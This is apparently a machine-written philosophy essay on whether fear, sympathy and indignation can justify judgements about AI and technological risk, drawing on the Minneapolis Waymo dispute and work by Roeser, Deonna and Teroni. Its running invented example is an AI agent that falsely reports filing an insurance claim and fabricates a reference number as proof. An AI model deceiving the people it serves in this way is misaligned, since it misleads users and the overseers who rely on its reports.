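# Whether moral emotions can justify judgements about AI risk or count as bias

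## What moral emotions are and how one could be evidence

A moral emotion is an emotion directed at something of moral importance, such as sympathy for a person who suffers, indignation at an injustice, guilt, or fear for oneself or others. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these emotions help or hinder judgement. Kant adopted the Stoic principle that a wise person is never in a state of affect, because affect blinds. Deonna and Teroni's *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (2025) quotes him as representative of a long tradition, then reports that most philosophers now disagree and think emotions help people find out what matters.

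AI has made the dispute a practical one. People fear AI systems, pity those the systems harm and are angry at the companies and officials responsible. Others often reply that such feelings are no guide to anything. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the safety fears were "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. A smaller dispute, about taxis in Minneapolis, is easier to analyse.

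### A quarrel over driverless taxis

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began testing its cars in Minneapolis with human drivers at the wheel. The following week the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *Minneapolis should welcome Waymo's self-driving cars*, attributed resistance to the cars to "robophobia", an irrational bias against machines even when they far outperform people. (He disclosed that he consults for an investor in Waymo, on matters unrelated to driverless cars.) He took the word from Woods (2022), who argues in *Robophobia* that human bias against machines that make decisions is bad for humans. Rozenshtein's example was the headlines and proposals for regulation that followed when a Waymo car killed Kit Kat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Human drivers kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States without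 a comparable outcry.

The other side did talk about fear. Council Member Jamal Osman said that "people are afraid", because thousands of immigrants depend on driving for Uber and Lyft, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025). His colleague Aisha Chughtai would support a ban, on the ground that the city should not allow experiments with driverless vehicles on its residents. Some council members then proposed an ordinance that would put a licensed, paid driver in every driverless taxi, which Waymo called a "de facto ban", as Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reported. Of a similar proposal in Boston a Waymo spokesman wrote that it would ban the cars "based entirely on vibes", a remark that appears in The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*

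The Minneapolis council passed its ordinance seven to six on 1 October 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. His opponents later got seven of the nine votes needed to override the veto.

The two sides probably weren't arguing about the same thing. Rozenshtein's main evidence is crash statistics, which address a fear of crashes. But Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told a council hearing that he worried about companies replacing drivers like him, whose earnings pay for rent and groceries (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026). A better safety record doesn't address that worry and, if anything, makes the replacement of drivers more likely. Rozenshtein grants that concerns about jobs are legitimate. Chughtai's objection to experiments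 on residents could also stand even if the experiment went well.

### The parts of an emotion

Mohammed's worry starts from hearing that Waymo and Tesla are coming to his city. Deonna and Teroni call the mental state from which an emotion starts its cognitive base. It may be a perception, a memory, a belief or something imagined, and it gives the emotion its object, in this case the replacement of drivers by machines. The emotion then presents the object as good or bad in a particular way. Fear presents it as a threat. An emotion also includes a feeling, which a bare judgement lacks, since one can judge that a stranger's job is at risk and feel nothing. Finally, an emotion includes an urge to act. In fear this is usually an urge to escape the threat or prevent it, and a driver can act on it by speaking at a public hearing.

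None of this requires the person to be able to put the matter into words. Deonna and Teroni point out that someone can be angry at unjust treatment without having mastered the concept of injustice.

Sympathy has the same parts. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis hearing that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly, and that he wonders whether his disability is the reason. If a council member sympathised with him, the cognitive base would be his testimony and the object would be his being left without a ride. To sympathise is to see another person's trouble as bad for that person and as a reason to help. Helping Salisbury meant letting the driverless cars in, so sympathy with him and sympathy with Mohammed supported opposite decisions.

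Indignation presents an act as unjust, so it requires someone to blame. People fear storms, but they are indignant at the builder who skimped on the roof. Indignation typically makes people want to protest or hold someone to account. A listener who heard Salisbury and became indignant would have shifted attention from his trouble to the drivers who cancelled, and would also have accepted that they had no good excuse.

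### Fit, justification and bias

An emotion is fitting when its object has the value that the emotion presents it as having. Anger at a gesture is fitting if the gesture is offensive, and fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Fit is roughly to emotions what truth is to beliefs, and it doesn't depend on whether the emotion is pleasant or useful. Terror at a real danger is fitting even when it makes someone freeze and does them no good.

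Philosophers disagree about how far an emotion's fit depends on the person who has it. Deonna and Teroni contrast two cases. A parent's pride in a daughter's graduation is fitting partly because of the parent's attachment to her. Indignation at a father who has beaten his toddler seems fitting no matter who feels it, even if the person reading the news report does not care about justice at all. Some philosophers treat all values like the first case, some treat them all like the second, and others treat some values like the first but moral values as objective, like the second.

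An emotion can also be fitting but too strong or too weak. Rozenshtein calls Kit Kat's death tragic and does not deny that grief was fitting, but he objects that the outrage was out of proportion to the public's calm about people killed by human drivers. The two reactions are inconsistent, but the comparison doesn't show which one is mistaken. San Franciscans may have cared too much about one cat, or everyone may care too little about the 40,000 people killed by human drivers.

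A fear can also fit by luck, as when a man dreads a bridge because of a dream and the bridge happens to be unsound. Whether someone's emotion or judgement is justified depends on their evidence. The usual kind of justification is prima facie, which means that it stands unless further evidence defeats it. If a neighbour says that your wheelbarrow is in the shed, you have prima facie justification for believing it until you get a defeater, such as learning that the neighbour is unreliable. Emotions have two sorts of defeater. One is evidence that the emotion does not fit, as when you are angry at a child for saying that you look old, but can see on reflection that there was no insult. The other is evidence that the emotion arose in an unreliable way. In an example from Deonna and Teroni, a man who attends anger management classes every week has reason to distrust his sense that people keep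 offending him.

At the Minneapolis hearing, Phoenix Stremski said that her Tesla had at times headed for a 15-foot-deep ditch during road construction season. That memory is about as good a reason as she could have to fear that car in roadworks. It gives her much less reason to fear Waymo's taxis, which are another company's cars, and good evidence about how those taxis handle roadworks could defeat even that reason. Theories of emotion differ on whether her fear itself adds any justification beyond what the memory provides.

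A bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Kitchen scales that always read 20 grams heavy are biased, while scales that read sometimes 20 grams heavy and sometimes 20 grams light have a random error. A difference in taste, such as one cook liking more salt than another, is not an error. Anyone who calls a fear biased therefore has to give a standard of correctness and show that the fear repeatedly departs from it in the same direction. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms that could produce such errors, including the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by whether one feels good or bad about it.

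People can check estimates of crash risk by counting crashes, but much of what divided Minneapolis has no such standard. MPR News notes that most of the state's driving laws assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash. A resident might accept somewhat more danger on the roads in exchange for having a person answerable for each accident. Rozenshtein would probably call that robophobia, but it may be a difference in values. Anyone who wanted to call it an error would first have to argue that answerability is worth less than the resident thinks. People who aren't afraid of a technology can also be biased. The philosopher Sabine Roeser observes in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that experts may judge a technology too favourably because they are enthusiastic about it or because their funding and prestige depend on it.

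### Risk and acceptable risk

In technical work, risk usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, its expected toll is ten deaths a year. A road on which ten people die every year has the same expected toll, so a calculation that uses only expected deaths treats the two risks as equal.

Roeser argues that the risks of road traffic and of a nuclear meltdown may differ morally. Road deaths happen one at a time, so safety can be improved over time, whereas nobody may be able to stop a meltdown once it has begun. She also names considerations that multiplying probability by harm leaves out: how a society distributes risks and benefits, whether the people exposed have agreed, and whether a harm is intended, results from negligence or occurs despite responsible conduct. An acceptable risk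 is one that somebody may impose, all things considered, so judging whether a risk is acceptable requires answering these moral questions as well as estimating probability and harm.

The Minneapolis argument raised many such questions. Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* reported that Shawn Stephenson, who lives downtown, said people should decide for themselves whether to ride if a company can show its cars are at least as safe as current services. That addresses passengers' consent, but pedestrians and cyclists share the street with the cars whether they agree to or not. Fairness is also at issue, since riders and Alphabet would gain while the city's rideshare drivers, who number nearly 10,000 according to one of the ordinance's sponsors, would lose. But the same considerations can support the cars. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without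 asking them, and if driverless taxis do crash less, a council that keeps them out is choosing the larger danger on the pedestrians' behalf.

### Evidence of danger, evidence of wrong, and motive

A resident's fear of driverless taxis can give the council evidence that the cars will hurt people, or that running them on public streets on the proposed terms would wrong someone. Whether a risk wrongs someone doesn't depend only on its size, since it can be wrong to impose a very small danger, and a large one can be acceptable to mountaineers who have chosen it. Roeser thinks sympathy and indignation are well suited to identifying moral features such as unfairness. She is more cautious about fear, which may rest on false beliefs about the facts and may persist after they are corrected, as fear of flying does in people who know how safe aircraft are.

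Fear can also move people to act, independently of its other two roles. Roeser reports that several researchers find people lack a sense of urgency about climate change, and she suggests that emotion could supply the missing motive. But unfounded fear can motivate people just as strongly.

Even good evidence does not settle how much weight a decision should give to people's emotions. In the passages of his veto letter that CBS News quotes, Frey sets the drivers' fears against testimony from disabled riders whose trips drivers had cancelled and from people worried about assault in ordinary rideshare cars. He does not call those fears irrational. A well-founded fear may have to give way to a stronger claim, but even an unfounded one may deserve some weight, if only because living in fear is itself a harm.

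### How much evidence a fear provides

For the first role there is a simple measure. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how much more often the sign occurs when a claim is true than when it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(fear, if dangerous) ÷ P(fear, if safe)

Suppose that people feel fear in 80% of the cases in which a technology is dangerous and in 40% of the cases in which it is safe, so the ratio is 2. If ten of 100 new technologies are dangerous, people fear eight of those ten and 36 of the 90 safe ones. Eight of the 44 technologies they fear are therefore dangerous, or about 18%, compared with 10% of all the technologies. This makes fear modest evidence of danger. Lack of fear is also evidence of safety, since only two of the 56 technologies that people don't fear are dangerous, or under 4%.

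If people also felt fear in 80% of the safe cases, they would fear eight dangerous technologies and 72 safe ones. Eight in 80 is 10%, the same proportion as at the start. The ratio of the two rates would be 1, so the fear would carry no information about danger, however sincere or intense it was.

The first example also shows that fear can be biased and still be evidence. People there raise 36 false alarms and miss only two real dangers, so their fear is biased by the definition above. Even so, learning that they are afraid nearly doubles the probability of danger. Showing that the public is too easily frightened therefore does not by itself show that its fear is worthless as evidence.

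Additional frightened people add evidence only to the extent that their fears arise independently. Two independent fears give a combined ratio of 4, which would raise the 10% to about 31%. If both people caught the fear from the same news story, the second person's fear adds nothing to the first's. How much a fear adds also depends on what one already knows. Someone who has studied the crash records learns little about crashes from a neighbour's unease, unless the neighbour has thought of something the records leave out, such as a Minnesota winter.

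This works because people can eventually check which technologies were dangerous. There is no comparable record of which risks were wrong to impose. To work out a ratio for indignation, we would have to sort past cases into just and unjust, and the moral judgements we used to sort them may themselves rest on emotions.

The questions arise with different emotions in eight cases.

| Case | Emotion | Question it tests |
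|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Public dread | Is dread an error about likelihood, or a judgement about which risks are acceptable? |
| Driverless cars | Fear of riding in them or sharing the road with them | Does fear follow how often the cars crash? |
| The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused parents of fraud | Compassion and indignation | Can these emotions show that a system wrongs people? |
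| Teenagers harmed by chatbots | Sympathy | Does sympathy with known victims show a wrong, and does it mislead about how common the harm is? |
| AI researchers' warnings | Alarm among experts | Is their alarm evidence that disaster is likely? |
| Proposals to stop AI development | Fear of catastrophe | What weight should fear have in the decision? |
| The polls of 2026 | Public fear of AI | Is it evidence of danger, of unacceptable risk, or of neither? |
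| Courts, treaties and AI rules | Fear, founded and unfounded | What weight do legal institutions give it? |

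## Whether an emotion can justify a moral judgement

A likelihood ratio measures how much an onlooker should learn from someone else's fear. Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether the frightened person is justified in the judgement she then makes. An invented example makes their answers easier to compare.

A company is testing an AI agent that does paperwork. A volunteer asks it to file a $60 insurance claim before a deadline. The agent misses the deadline, tells him it has filed the claim and, when he asks for proof, makes up a reference number. A tester who reads the transcript is alarmed and judges the agent unfit for release.

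The tester expects the agent to deceive other people, thinks that deceiving someone who relies on it wrongs that person, and concludes that the company shouldn't release the agent. That conclusion also depends on matters the transcript doesn't cover, such as how much good the agent would do and whether engineers can fix the fault. Defenders of emotion rarely claim that a feeling could establish all of this. Harrison (2021), in *Affective Justification*, states their thesis more narrowly: an emotion can give immediate, prima facie justification to the belief about value that goes with it. Guilt at breaking a promise, for example, can support the belief that one acted wrongly. The tester's alarm is fear on behalf of the people who would use the agent, so it would support the belief that the agent is a danger to them. This support is immediate in the sense that it doesn't come from other beliefs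 about value that she already holds.

### If alarm like hers is usually right

On the reliability view, a judgement is justified if the process that led to it mostly produces true judgements. Remembering where you left the wheelbarrow justifies your belief about where it is, because memory is mostly right about such things. Deonna and Teroni apply the same test to emotions. The tester's judgement is justified if alarm like hers mostly leads to true judgements, even if she doesn't know that it does.

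The reliability view sets a stricter test than a likelihood ratio above 1. In the earlier example of 100 new technologies, fear nearly doubled the probability that a technology was dangerous, yet anyone who judged a technology dangerous because they feared it would have been wrong 36 times out of 44. The fear was evidence of danger, but on the reliability view it didn't justify that judgement.

The tester may do much better. Suppose that transcripts have alarmed her 50 times and that further trials confirmed the fault in 40 of those cases. But her own record with transcripts may not be the right one to use. Alarm among all the company's employees might be right only one time in five, and her alarm at transcripts that involve money might be right nine times in ten. Deonna and Teroni point out that anyone who holds the view has to fix the scope of the process first, and the result changes with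 the choice. The 40 confirmations also cover only part of what she judged, because running the agent again can show that it keeps making up reference numbers but not that doing so wrongs anybody.

Harrison thinks reliability wouldn't be enough even if these problems had answers. Her objection adapts a standard puzzle about clairvoyance, in which someone has accurate hunches about distant events but no reason to trust them. Suppose the tester's alarm responds to a pattern in the timing of the agent's messages that happens to accompany faults, but the tester hasn't noticed the pattern and couldn't explain it. Most of her judgements would be true, but she couldn't tell that they were any better than guesses.

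Harrison's own proposal ties justification to learned competence. A tester who has read hundreds of transcripts, and found out afterwards which of them mattered, has learned to respond well to this kind of situation. A new recruit might feel the same alarm at the same transcript without having learned this. On Harrison's account, that difference affects whether their alarm justifies a judgement, and the tester's competence may well not extend beyond this kind of work.

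### If alarm is like seeing

When you see a red apple on a table, you are justified in believing that it is there without first establishing that your eyes are reliable. You would lose that justification only if you had a reason for doubt, such as remembering that you had just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms. Sabine Döring, Christine Tappolet and Adam Pelser have defended the idea that emotions justify beliefs about value in a similar way. Fear makes its object seem threatening, and its seeming threatening is a reason to believe that it is. The most popular version of this idea is called emotional dogmatism.

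On this view, the tester's alarm justifies her belief straight away, even on her first day in the job, but she can easily lose that justification. If she checks the log and finds that the insurer's website confirmed the claim and issued the reference number by mistake, then the agent passed on the website's error and deceived nobody. She may still feel uneasy, but her alarm no longer justifies her belief.

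The view is attractive partly because it stops a regress. If every justified belief about value had to rest on another one, the tester could always ask what justified the last. Some philosophers stop the regress with a faculty of rational intuition that grasps moral truths directly, but critics find that faculty mysterious. By contrast, as Harrison observes, nobody needs convincing that emotions exist. The view would also explain why people tend to trust their emotions while they are having them.

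Dogmatism's main difficulty is with people who don't know how unreliable they are. A dogmatist can accept that the man in anger management classes has a defeater for his sense of offence. But Deonna and Teroni also describe a man who is just as irascible but hasn't noticed, and who angrily refuses to attend the classes. His judgements that people have offended him look no better justified than the first man's. The same problem arises if a disaster in the tester's last job has left her alarmed by every odd transcript without her realising it. Her alarm feels the same to her as a more level-headed colleague's alarm would feel to that colleague. A dogmatist can say that she is justified anyway, which seems too generous. If the dogmatist instead counts her unreliability against her even though she is unaware of it, the view starts to become the reliability view.

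### If the alarm is the judgement

Both of these views treat the alarm as separate from the judgement that may rest on it. Sabine Roeser denies that they are separate. Her position, affectual intuitionism, starts from ethical intuitionism, the theory that people can know some objective moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Traditional intuitionists thought that reason supplied this knowledge, but Roeser thinks that the intuitions are typically emotions. Tropman, in a review with the same title as Roeser's 2011 book, *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, explains that on this theory a moral emotion consists of a moral judgement, a positive or negative attitude towards whoever or whatever is being judged, and a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. The pangs of guilt and the judgement that one did wrong are therefore parts of the same emotion.

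If Roeser is right, the tester's alarm at what the agent did is itself her judgement of it, not a feeling from which she then draws a conclusion. Roeser argues that such a judgement can be justified because moral emotions are reliable, in that they generally respond to moral facts. In one of her examples, which comes from the philosopher Margaret Little, someone who felt no sympathy might walk past an abandoned child without noticing that the child needed help.

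Tropman accepts the example but doubts that it supports Roeser's theory. The example shows that emotions help people notice what matters, and a traditional intuitionist can agree with that. Roeser has to show that a feeling is an essential part of the judgement itself, which is a stronger claim, and experience seems to be evidence against it. The tester may judge an agent unfit without feeling any alarm by her fortieth transcript of the week. Roeser would answer that the feeling is still there but has weakened, or that some other state of mind has overwhelmed it. Tropman finds it just as plausible that people sometimes feel outrage first and then base a belief on it.

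Roeser also appeals to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who could no longer feel emotions after brain damage. Their IQ was unchanged and they could still make general moral judgements, but they became rude and could not make moral or practical decisions in concrete situations. Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, thinks these cases show that people need emotions for moral know-how, the ability to read a situation and respond to it. They are weaker evidence that people need emotions to know moral truths that they can write down and teach. A patient like Damasio's might be bad at testing AI agents and still know that an agent shouldn't invent proof.

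### Why are you alarmed?

If the tester tells a colleague that the agent is dangerous and gives her alarm as the reason, the colleague will want to know why she was alarmed. Deonna and Teroni think this question is a serious problem for the comparison between emotion and seeing. People have reasons for being alarmed or angry, which others can ask for and find good or bad, but they don't have reasons for seeing an apple as red. If the tester's alarm was itself unjustified, it can hardly justify her judgement about the agent.

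The tester does have an answer. The agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, and it made up a reference number when the volunteer asked for proof. But those facts also seem to be good reasons for judging the agent dangerous, so it is unclear what her alarm adds. This is the redundancy objection, pressed by Michael Brady and by Deonna and Teroni. On their account, an emotion at best passes on the evidence behind it and adds none of its own. A review form that listed both the false reference number and the tester's alarm about it would count the same thing twice.

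The objection applies to someone who has the facts. But if a manager hears only that an experienced tester is alarmed, her alarm is still a sign of facts he hasn't seen.

The strength of the objection depends on what justified the tester's alarm. If her alarm could be justified only after she had judged the agent dangerous, it can't justify that judgement. Some philosophers think she needs only an earlier impression of danger, a sense that something in the transcript is menacing. But that impression could support her judgement directly, so the alarm still isn't needed to justify it.

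Deonna and Teroni also describe what they call the simple view, on which the tester's alarm is more likely to be justified. Suppose a dog is threatening because of its sharp teeth and erratic behaviour. Someone who notices them can be justified in fearing the dog without first thinking or sensing that it is a threat. In the same way, the tester's awareness of what the agent did would be enough to justify the alarm.

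To tell whether the tester is responding to danger or merely to a made-up number, one can ask what she would have felt if things had been different. In Deonna and Teroni's example, Jane is angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had read her private emails, but not if he had stepped on her foot by accident. This pattern suggests that her anger is a response to offence. The tester's alarm would pass a similar test if a forged receipt would have alarmed her as much as the reference number did, and if she would have calmed down on learning of the insurer's mistake.

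The simple view also allows a reply to the redundancy objection. To judge that the agent is a threat, the tester has to apply the concept of a threat. But threats such as a dog with sharp teeth, a rotten floorboard and a made-up reference number have very little in common that one could list. According to this reply, they belong together because people experience them all with fear. The tester's awareness of the facts justifies her alarm, which then guides her in applying the concept, so both the awareness and the alarm contribute to her judgement.

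Deonna and Teroni present this reply as attractive but raise a difficulty. If knowing the facts can justify alarm without any earlier sense of danger, it isn't clear why the same knowledge couldn't justify the judgement directly. The reply seems strongest for new cases. If the company already has a rule that no agent may make up evidence, a tester with the transcript can apply the rule without feeling anything, so the redundancy objection looks correct there. But somebody first had to see that making up evidence should be prohibited, and that person may well have needed to be alarmed to see it.

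### Attention, understanding and shortcuts

Philosophers who accept the objection usually give emotions another role. Brady compares them to alarm bells. If a noise wakes you at night and scares you, you get up to find out whether there is any danger. The tester's alarm might lead her to check the logs of other trials, and she might find that the agent made up reference numbers in six of them. Those six cases would support her judgement far better than the first transcript did, and without the alarm she might never have looked. Alarm doesn't have to be right very often to be useful, because a search that finds nothing takes only an afternoon.

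The danger is that people search only where they feel something. *No Need to Get Emotional?*, a paper on emotions and heuristics, describes emotions as mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. People who wonder how risky it is to fly tend to think of crashes they have heard about instead of how often planes crash. The tester might likewise judge how much harm the agent will do by how alarmed she feels. The paper argues that such shortcuts often work well, especially when time is short, but that emotions are not the final authority on beliefs about value. It also cites evidence that people respond weakly to dangers that are distant or build up slowly, as with smoking. An agent that chose a slightly overpriced insurance policy for every customer could cost people far more than $60 each, and its transcripts might alarm nobody.

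Emotions may also help people understand what they are judging. The philosopher Peter Goldie described how he had thought of ice as dangerous before he slipped on it, but thought of the danger in a new way once he was afraid. Deonna and Teroni compare someone incapable of anger or amusement to someone born blind, who can use colour words correctly but lacks something that sighted people understand by them. Philosophers known as neo-sentimentalists say that to understand that something is dangerous is to understand that it makes fear appropriate.

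If that is right, a tester incapable of fear could fill in the review form but might not fully understand what "danger to users" meant. Understanding the concept still wouldn't show that this agent was dangerous. And a tester who has often been afraid can apply the concept calmly now.

### Runaway trolleys and evolved reactions

Other critics grant that emotions influence moral judgement and conclude that we should discount the judgements they influence. The best-known argument of this kind relies on the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene, which *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) examines in detail. In one of Greene's cases, you are driving a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless you hit a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people judge it appropriate to hit the switch. In another case, you are on a footbridge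 next to a very large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people judge this inappropriate, although here too one person would die and five would live.

In a 2001 study, Greene and his colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record people's brain activity while they judged such cases. Dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which one harms someone up close, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than other dilemmas did. The researchers proposed that two kinds of mental process compete. On their account, fast emotional processes drive judgements typical of deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even if they would do more good. Slower, more flexible processes drive judgements typical of consequentialism, on which only the results of an act matter. A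 2008 experiment by the same group fits this proposal, since giving people an extra mental task interfered with their consequentialist judgements but not their deontological ones.

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer draw a moral conclusion from this psychology, which is that we should discount deontological intuitions about such cases but not consequentialist ones. They argue that for most of human history people could attack each other only at close range, so evolution could give us a strong reaction against pushing someone to his death but not against hitting a switch. They think it makes no moral difference whether a killing is of the ancient or the modern kind, so they don't trust a reaction that depends on it.

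One could argue against the tester in the same way. Suppose the agent met the deadline for 500 other volunteers, many of whom would have missed it on their own, and nothing in those transcripts alarmed her. People evolved to react strongly to someone who lies to their face, and the volunteer's transcript reads like a conversation with a liar. A critic following Singer and Greene would tell her to set the reaction aside and compare the one missed claim with the 500 successful ones.

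Berker replies that such arguments face a dilemma. They may infer that a judgement is untrustworthy just because it is emotional or evolved, which is a bad inference, since evolution also gave us eyesight. Or they may add a premise about which features of a case are morally irrelevant, such as whether one kills by pushing or by hitting a switch. The argument is then better, but the added premise is itself a moral intuition, and brain scans don't support it. Anyone who accepts it can reject the usual judgement about the footbridge without the scans. Berker does allow that neuroscience could inform moral conclusions more indirectly.

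Psychology could help in a case like the tester's. Suppose an experiment showed that transcripts alarmed testers when the agent had a human name, but not when the same agent had a serial number. That would be a strong reason to distrust their alarm, because nearly everyone agrees that the name shouldn't matter. There is no such agreement about lying. Deontologists and consequentialists disagree about whether deceiving a person is bad apart from its consequences, so a critic can't assume that it isn't. *No Need to Get Emotional?* also cautions that people can apply either kind of theory quickly or reflectively. A fast reaction therefore isn't necessarily deontological, since the judgement that one should save the most people can also be a gut reaction.

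A broader evolutionary argument doesn't depend on trolley cases. Natural selection favoured moral reactions that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, and it would have done so whether or not those reactions matched any objective moral truth. Roeser answers that an evolved reaction might still track the truth. Tropman objects that Roeser shows only that this is possible and gives no reason to think it actually happens. This is a serious gap in affectual intuitionism, but the evolutionary argument gives little reason to distrust emotions in particular. Evolution presumably also explains why we think that pain is bad, which is a belief consequentialists rely on.

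### Roeser's critics and her answers

In her 2018 book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser applied her theory to technology, arguing that moral emotions can help people judge whether a technological risk is just, fair and respectful of autonomy. The book covers debates about nuclear energy and climate change, among others, and Roeser has more recently written about AI. In 2020 the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published several critical commentaries on the book, along with her reply, which has the same title (Roeser 2020).

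Hayenhjelm finds the theory most convincing when everything that matters is visible, as when someone has left a baby in the baking sun. Decisions about risk are seldom so clear, because the harm hasn't happened yet and often nobody knows who the victims will be. The tester's case falls in between, since she knows what happened to one volunteer but has to judge a product that thousands of strangers might use. Hayenhjelm adds that an emotion can respond only to a situation as someone presents it. If the tester had read a summary that mentioned "an unverified reference number", she might have felt nothing.

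Roeser agrees that emotions are not equally reliable in concrete and abstract cases, but she denies that this makes them useless in abstract ones, because people also have emotions while they deliberate about complicated and faraway situations. Thinking abstractly also carries the risk of losing sight of what events mean for the people who live through them. She points out that complex cases make reasoning more fallible as well. These points are fair, but they give the tester no way to tell how far to trust her alarm about strangers when she formed it by reading about one man.

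Hayenhjelm's deeper worry is that moral emotions are hard to check. Someone who suspects that she has misjudged a colour can look again in better light. Moral disagreements don't seem to work this way. One person sees cruelty where another sees justice, and the difference may come from beliefs they already held. Roeser recommends checking one's emotions against reason and against other emotions, such as compassion. But if there is no independent standard of right and wrong to test compassion against, it is unclear how we would know that it is the right check.

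Roeser replies that the moral truths themselves are the standard. People need empirical knowledge, logical reasoning and emotion to find them, and each of these can go wrong and needs its own kind of check. In a disagreement we should listen to more points of view. We should be humble even when we agree, because everyone in a group may share the same blind spot. On this account, the moral truths would make the tester right, but Roeser doesn't explain how she and an unworried colleague could find out which of them is right if they still disagreed after a long and sympathetic conversation.

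Traditional intuitionists have much the same problem, since their arguments also end in basic beliefs that they can't argue for. Roeser gives the example of a racist who reasons consistently from the premise that some people are worth less than others. More argument may never change his view, but compassion for someone he had looked down on might. We can call this an improvement in his moral knowledge, and not just a change of mind, only if we already believe that people have equal worth. Almost all readers believe this, which makes the example persuasive but a poor model for cases where decent people disagree.

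Hayenhjelm also asks how one gets from a value to a conclusion about what to do. The tester might be right that deception is bad and still be wrong that the company should withhold the agent. Emotions might help us form moral principles, which would then largely determine what to do. Or emotions might also determine what is right, all things considered. Roeser rejects master principles and prefers to judge case by case, so she can't easily rely on principles to get from the value to the conclusion.

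Hayenhjelm had read Roeser as saying that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, and a third commentator, Steffen Steinert, had asked whether some moral intuitions might not be emotional. Roeser concedes that some may be purely rational, and that whether an emotion is a source of moral knowledge depends on the person and the circumstances. The tester's calm colleague may therefore know exactly what the tester knows. Roeser also accepts that one very competent person could in theory grasp the moral truth alone. But she thinks that in practice everyone needs correction from others, which is one reason she recommends emotional deliberation.

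Nyholm (2020, *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*) likes Roeser's practical advice but thinks she defends it with far more philosophy than it needs. He argues more simply that we should consult our emotions, among other things, because they point us towards our values and ethical reasoning should draw on the full range of those values. The tester's alarm shows that she cares about honesty towards people who rely on the agent, so the company should consider honesty as well as the number of claims filed on time.

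This argument doesn't rely on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or feels. Nyholm cites a survey from about ten years earlier in which 56.4% of respondents, most of them academic philosophers, accepted or leaned towards realism. But he thinks most realists would reject Roeser's version, on which people perceive moral aspects of the world through their emotions. Derek Parfit, for example, held that people reach moral truths by thinking and arguing, and that there is nothing to perceive. Ronald Dworkin joked that there would have to be moral particles, called "morons", for people to interact with moral properties.

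Roeser answers that jokes aren't arguments, and that several well-known realists hold views close to hers. She thinks people first need the empirical facts, and that emotion then makes them sensitive to the moral importance of those facts. She doesn't think they perceive moral facts separately from ordinary ones. She accepts that one can follow her advice without being a realist, but thinks realism strengthens the position because it is the most convincing way to avoid relativism.

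She has a point, because Nyholm's argument can show that the tester values honesty but not that the tester is right to value it. A colleague who cares only about the number of claims filed also has values, and his irritation at a delayed release shows them just as clearly. This may not matter much if the aim is to make sure that a discussion leaves nothing out, but it matters a great deal if the tester says that her colleague is wrong.

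### What it would take for the tester's alarm to count

Suppose the company's head of release wants to know whether to give the alarm any weight. If she holds the reliability view, she should look up what happened after earlier alarms like this one, and she should be able to defend her choice of which alarms to include. On Harrison's view, she should also find out how the tester learned what to be alarmed by.

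A dogmatist would ask much less of the tester, who only has to be alarmed at what the agent did and know of nothing that defeats her alarm, such as the insurer's mistake or her own habit of being alarmed by everything. Roeser holds that the alarm is already a judgement, but a fallible one. The tester would need to get the facts right and reason consistently, and she should find out how her colleagues and the volunteer feel about the same transcript.

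A head of release who accepts the redundancy objection should read the transcript. After that, the tester's alarm could still count as evidence if no existing rule covered what the agent did and if someone had to feel alarm to recognise the made-up number as a threat. On Brady's account, the alarm was useful if it led the tester to the six other cases, whatever its value as evidence.

Singer and Greene would want to know what caused the tester's alarm. If it was the agent's human name, they could dismiss her reaction, and hardly anyone would object. If it was the agent's lie to the volunteer, she would need some argument other than her own alarm to show that the lie was wrong even though the agent helped 500 other people.

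## Dread of nuclear power and the dispute over public fear

Unlike the tester, who was alarmed by something the agent had done, people who feared nuclear power in the 1970s mostly feared something that hadn't happened, since no American power reactor had killed a member of the public. Even before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which later led to a Supreme Court case about fear, opponents had caused costly delays to American plants and political turmoil in several European countries, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Technical experts complained of emotionalism, and some wanted to educate the public about the "real" risks.

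In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed measuring acceptable risk by what society already tolerated. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. But people may tolerate a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A group of psychologists in Oregon decided to ask people directly what risks they found acceptable.

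### How people rated nuclear power

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants judged benefits and others judged risks. Those who judged risks considered the chance of dying, gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky.

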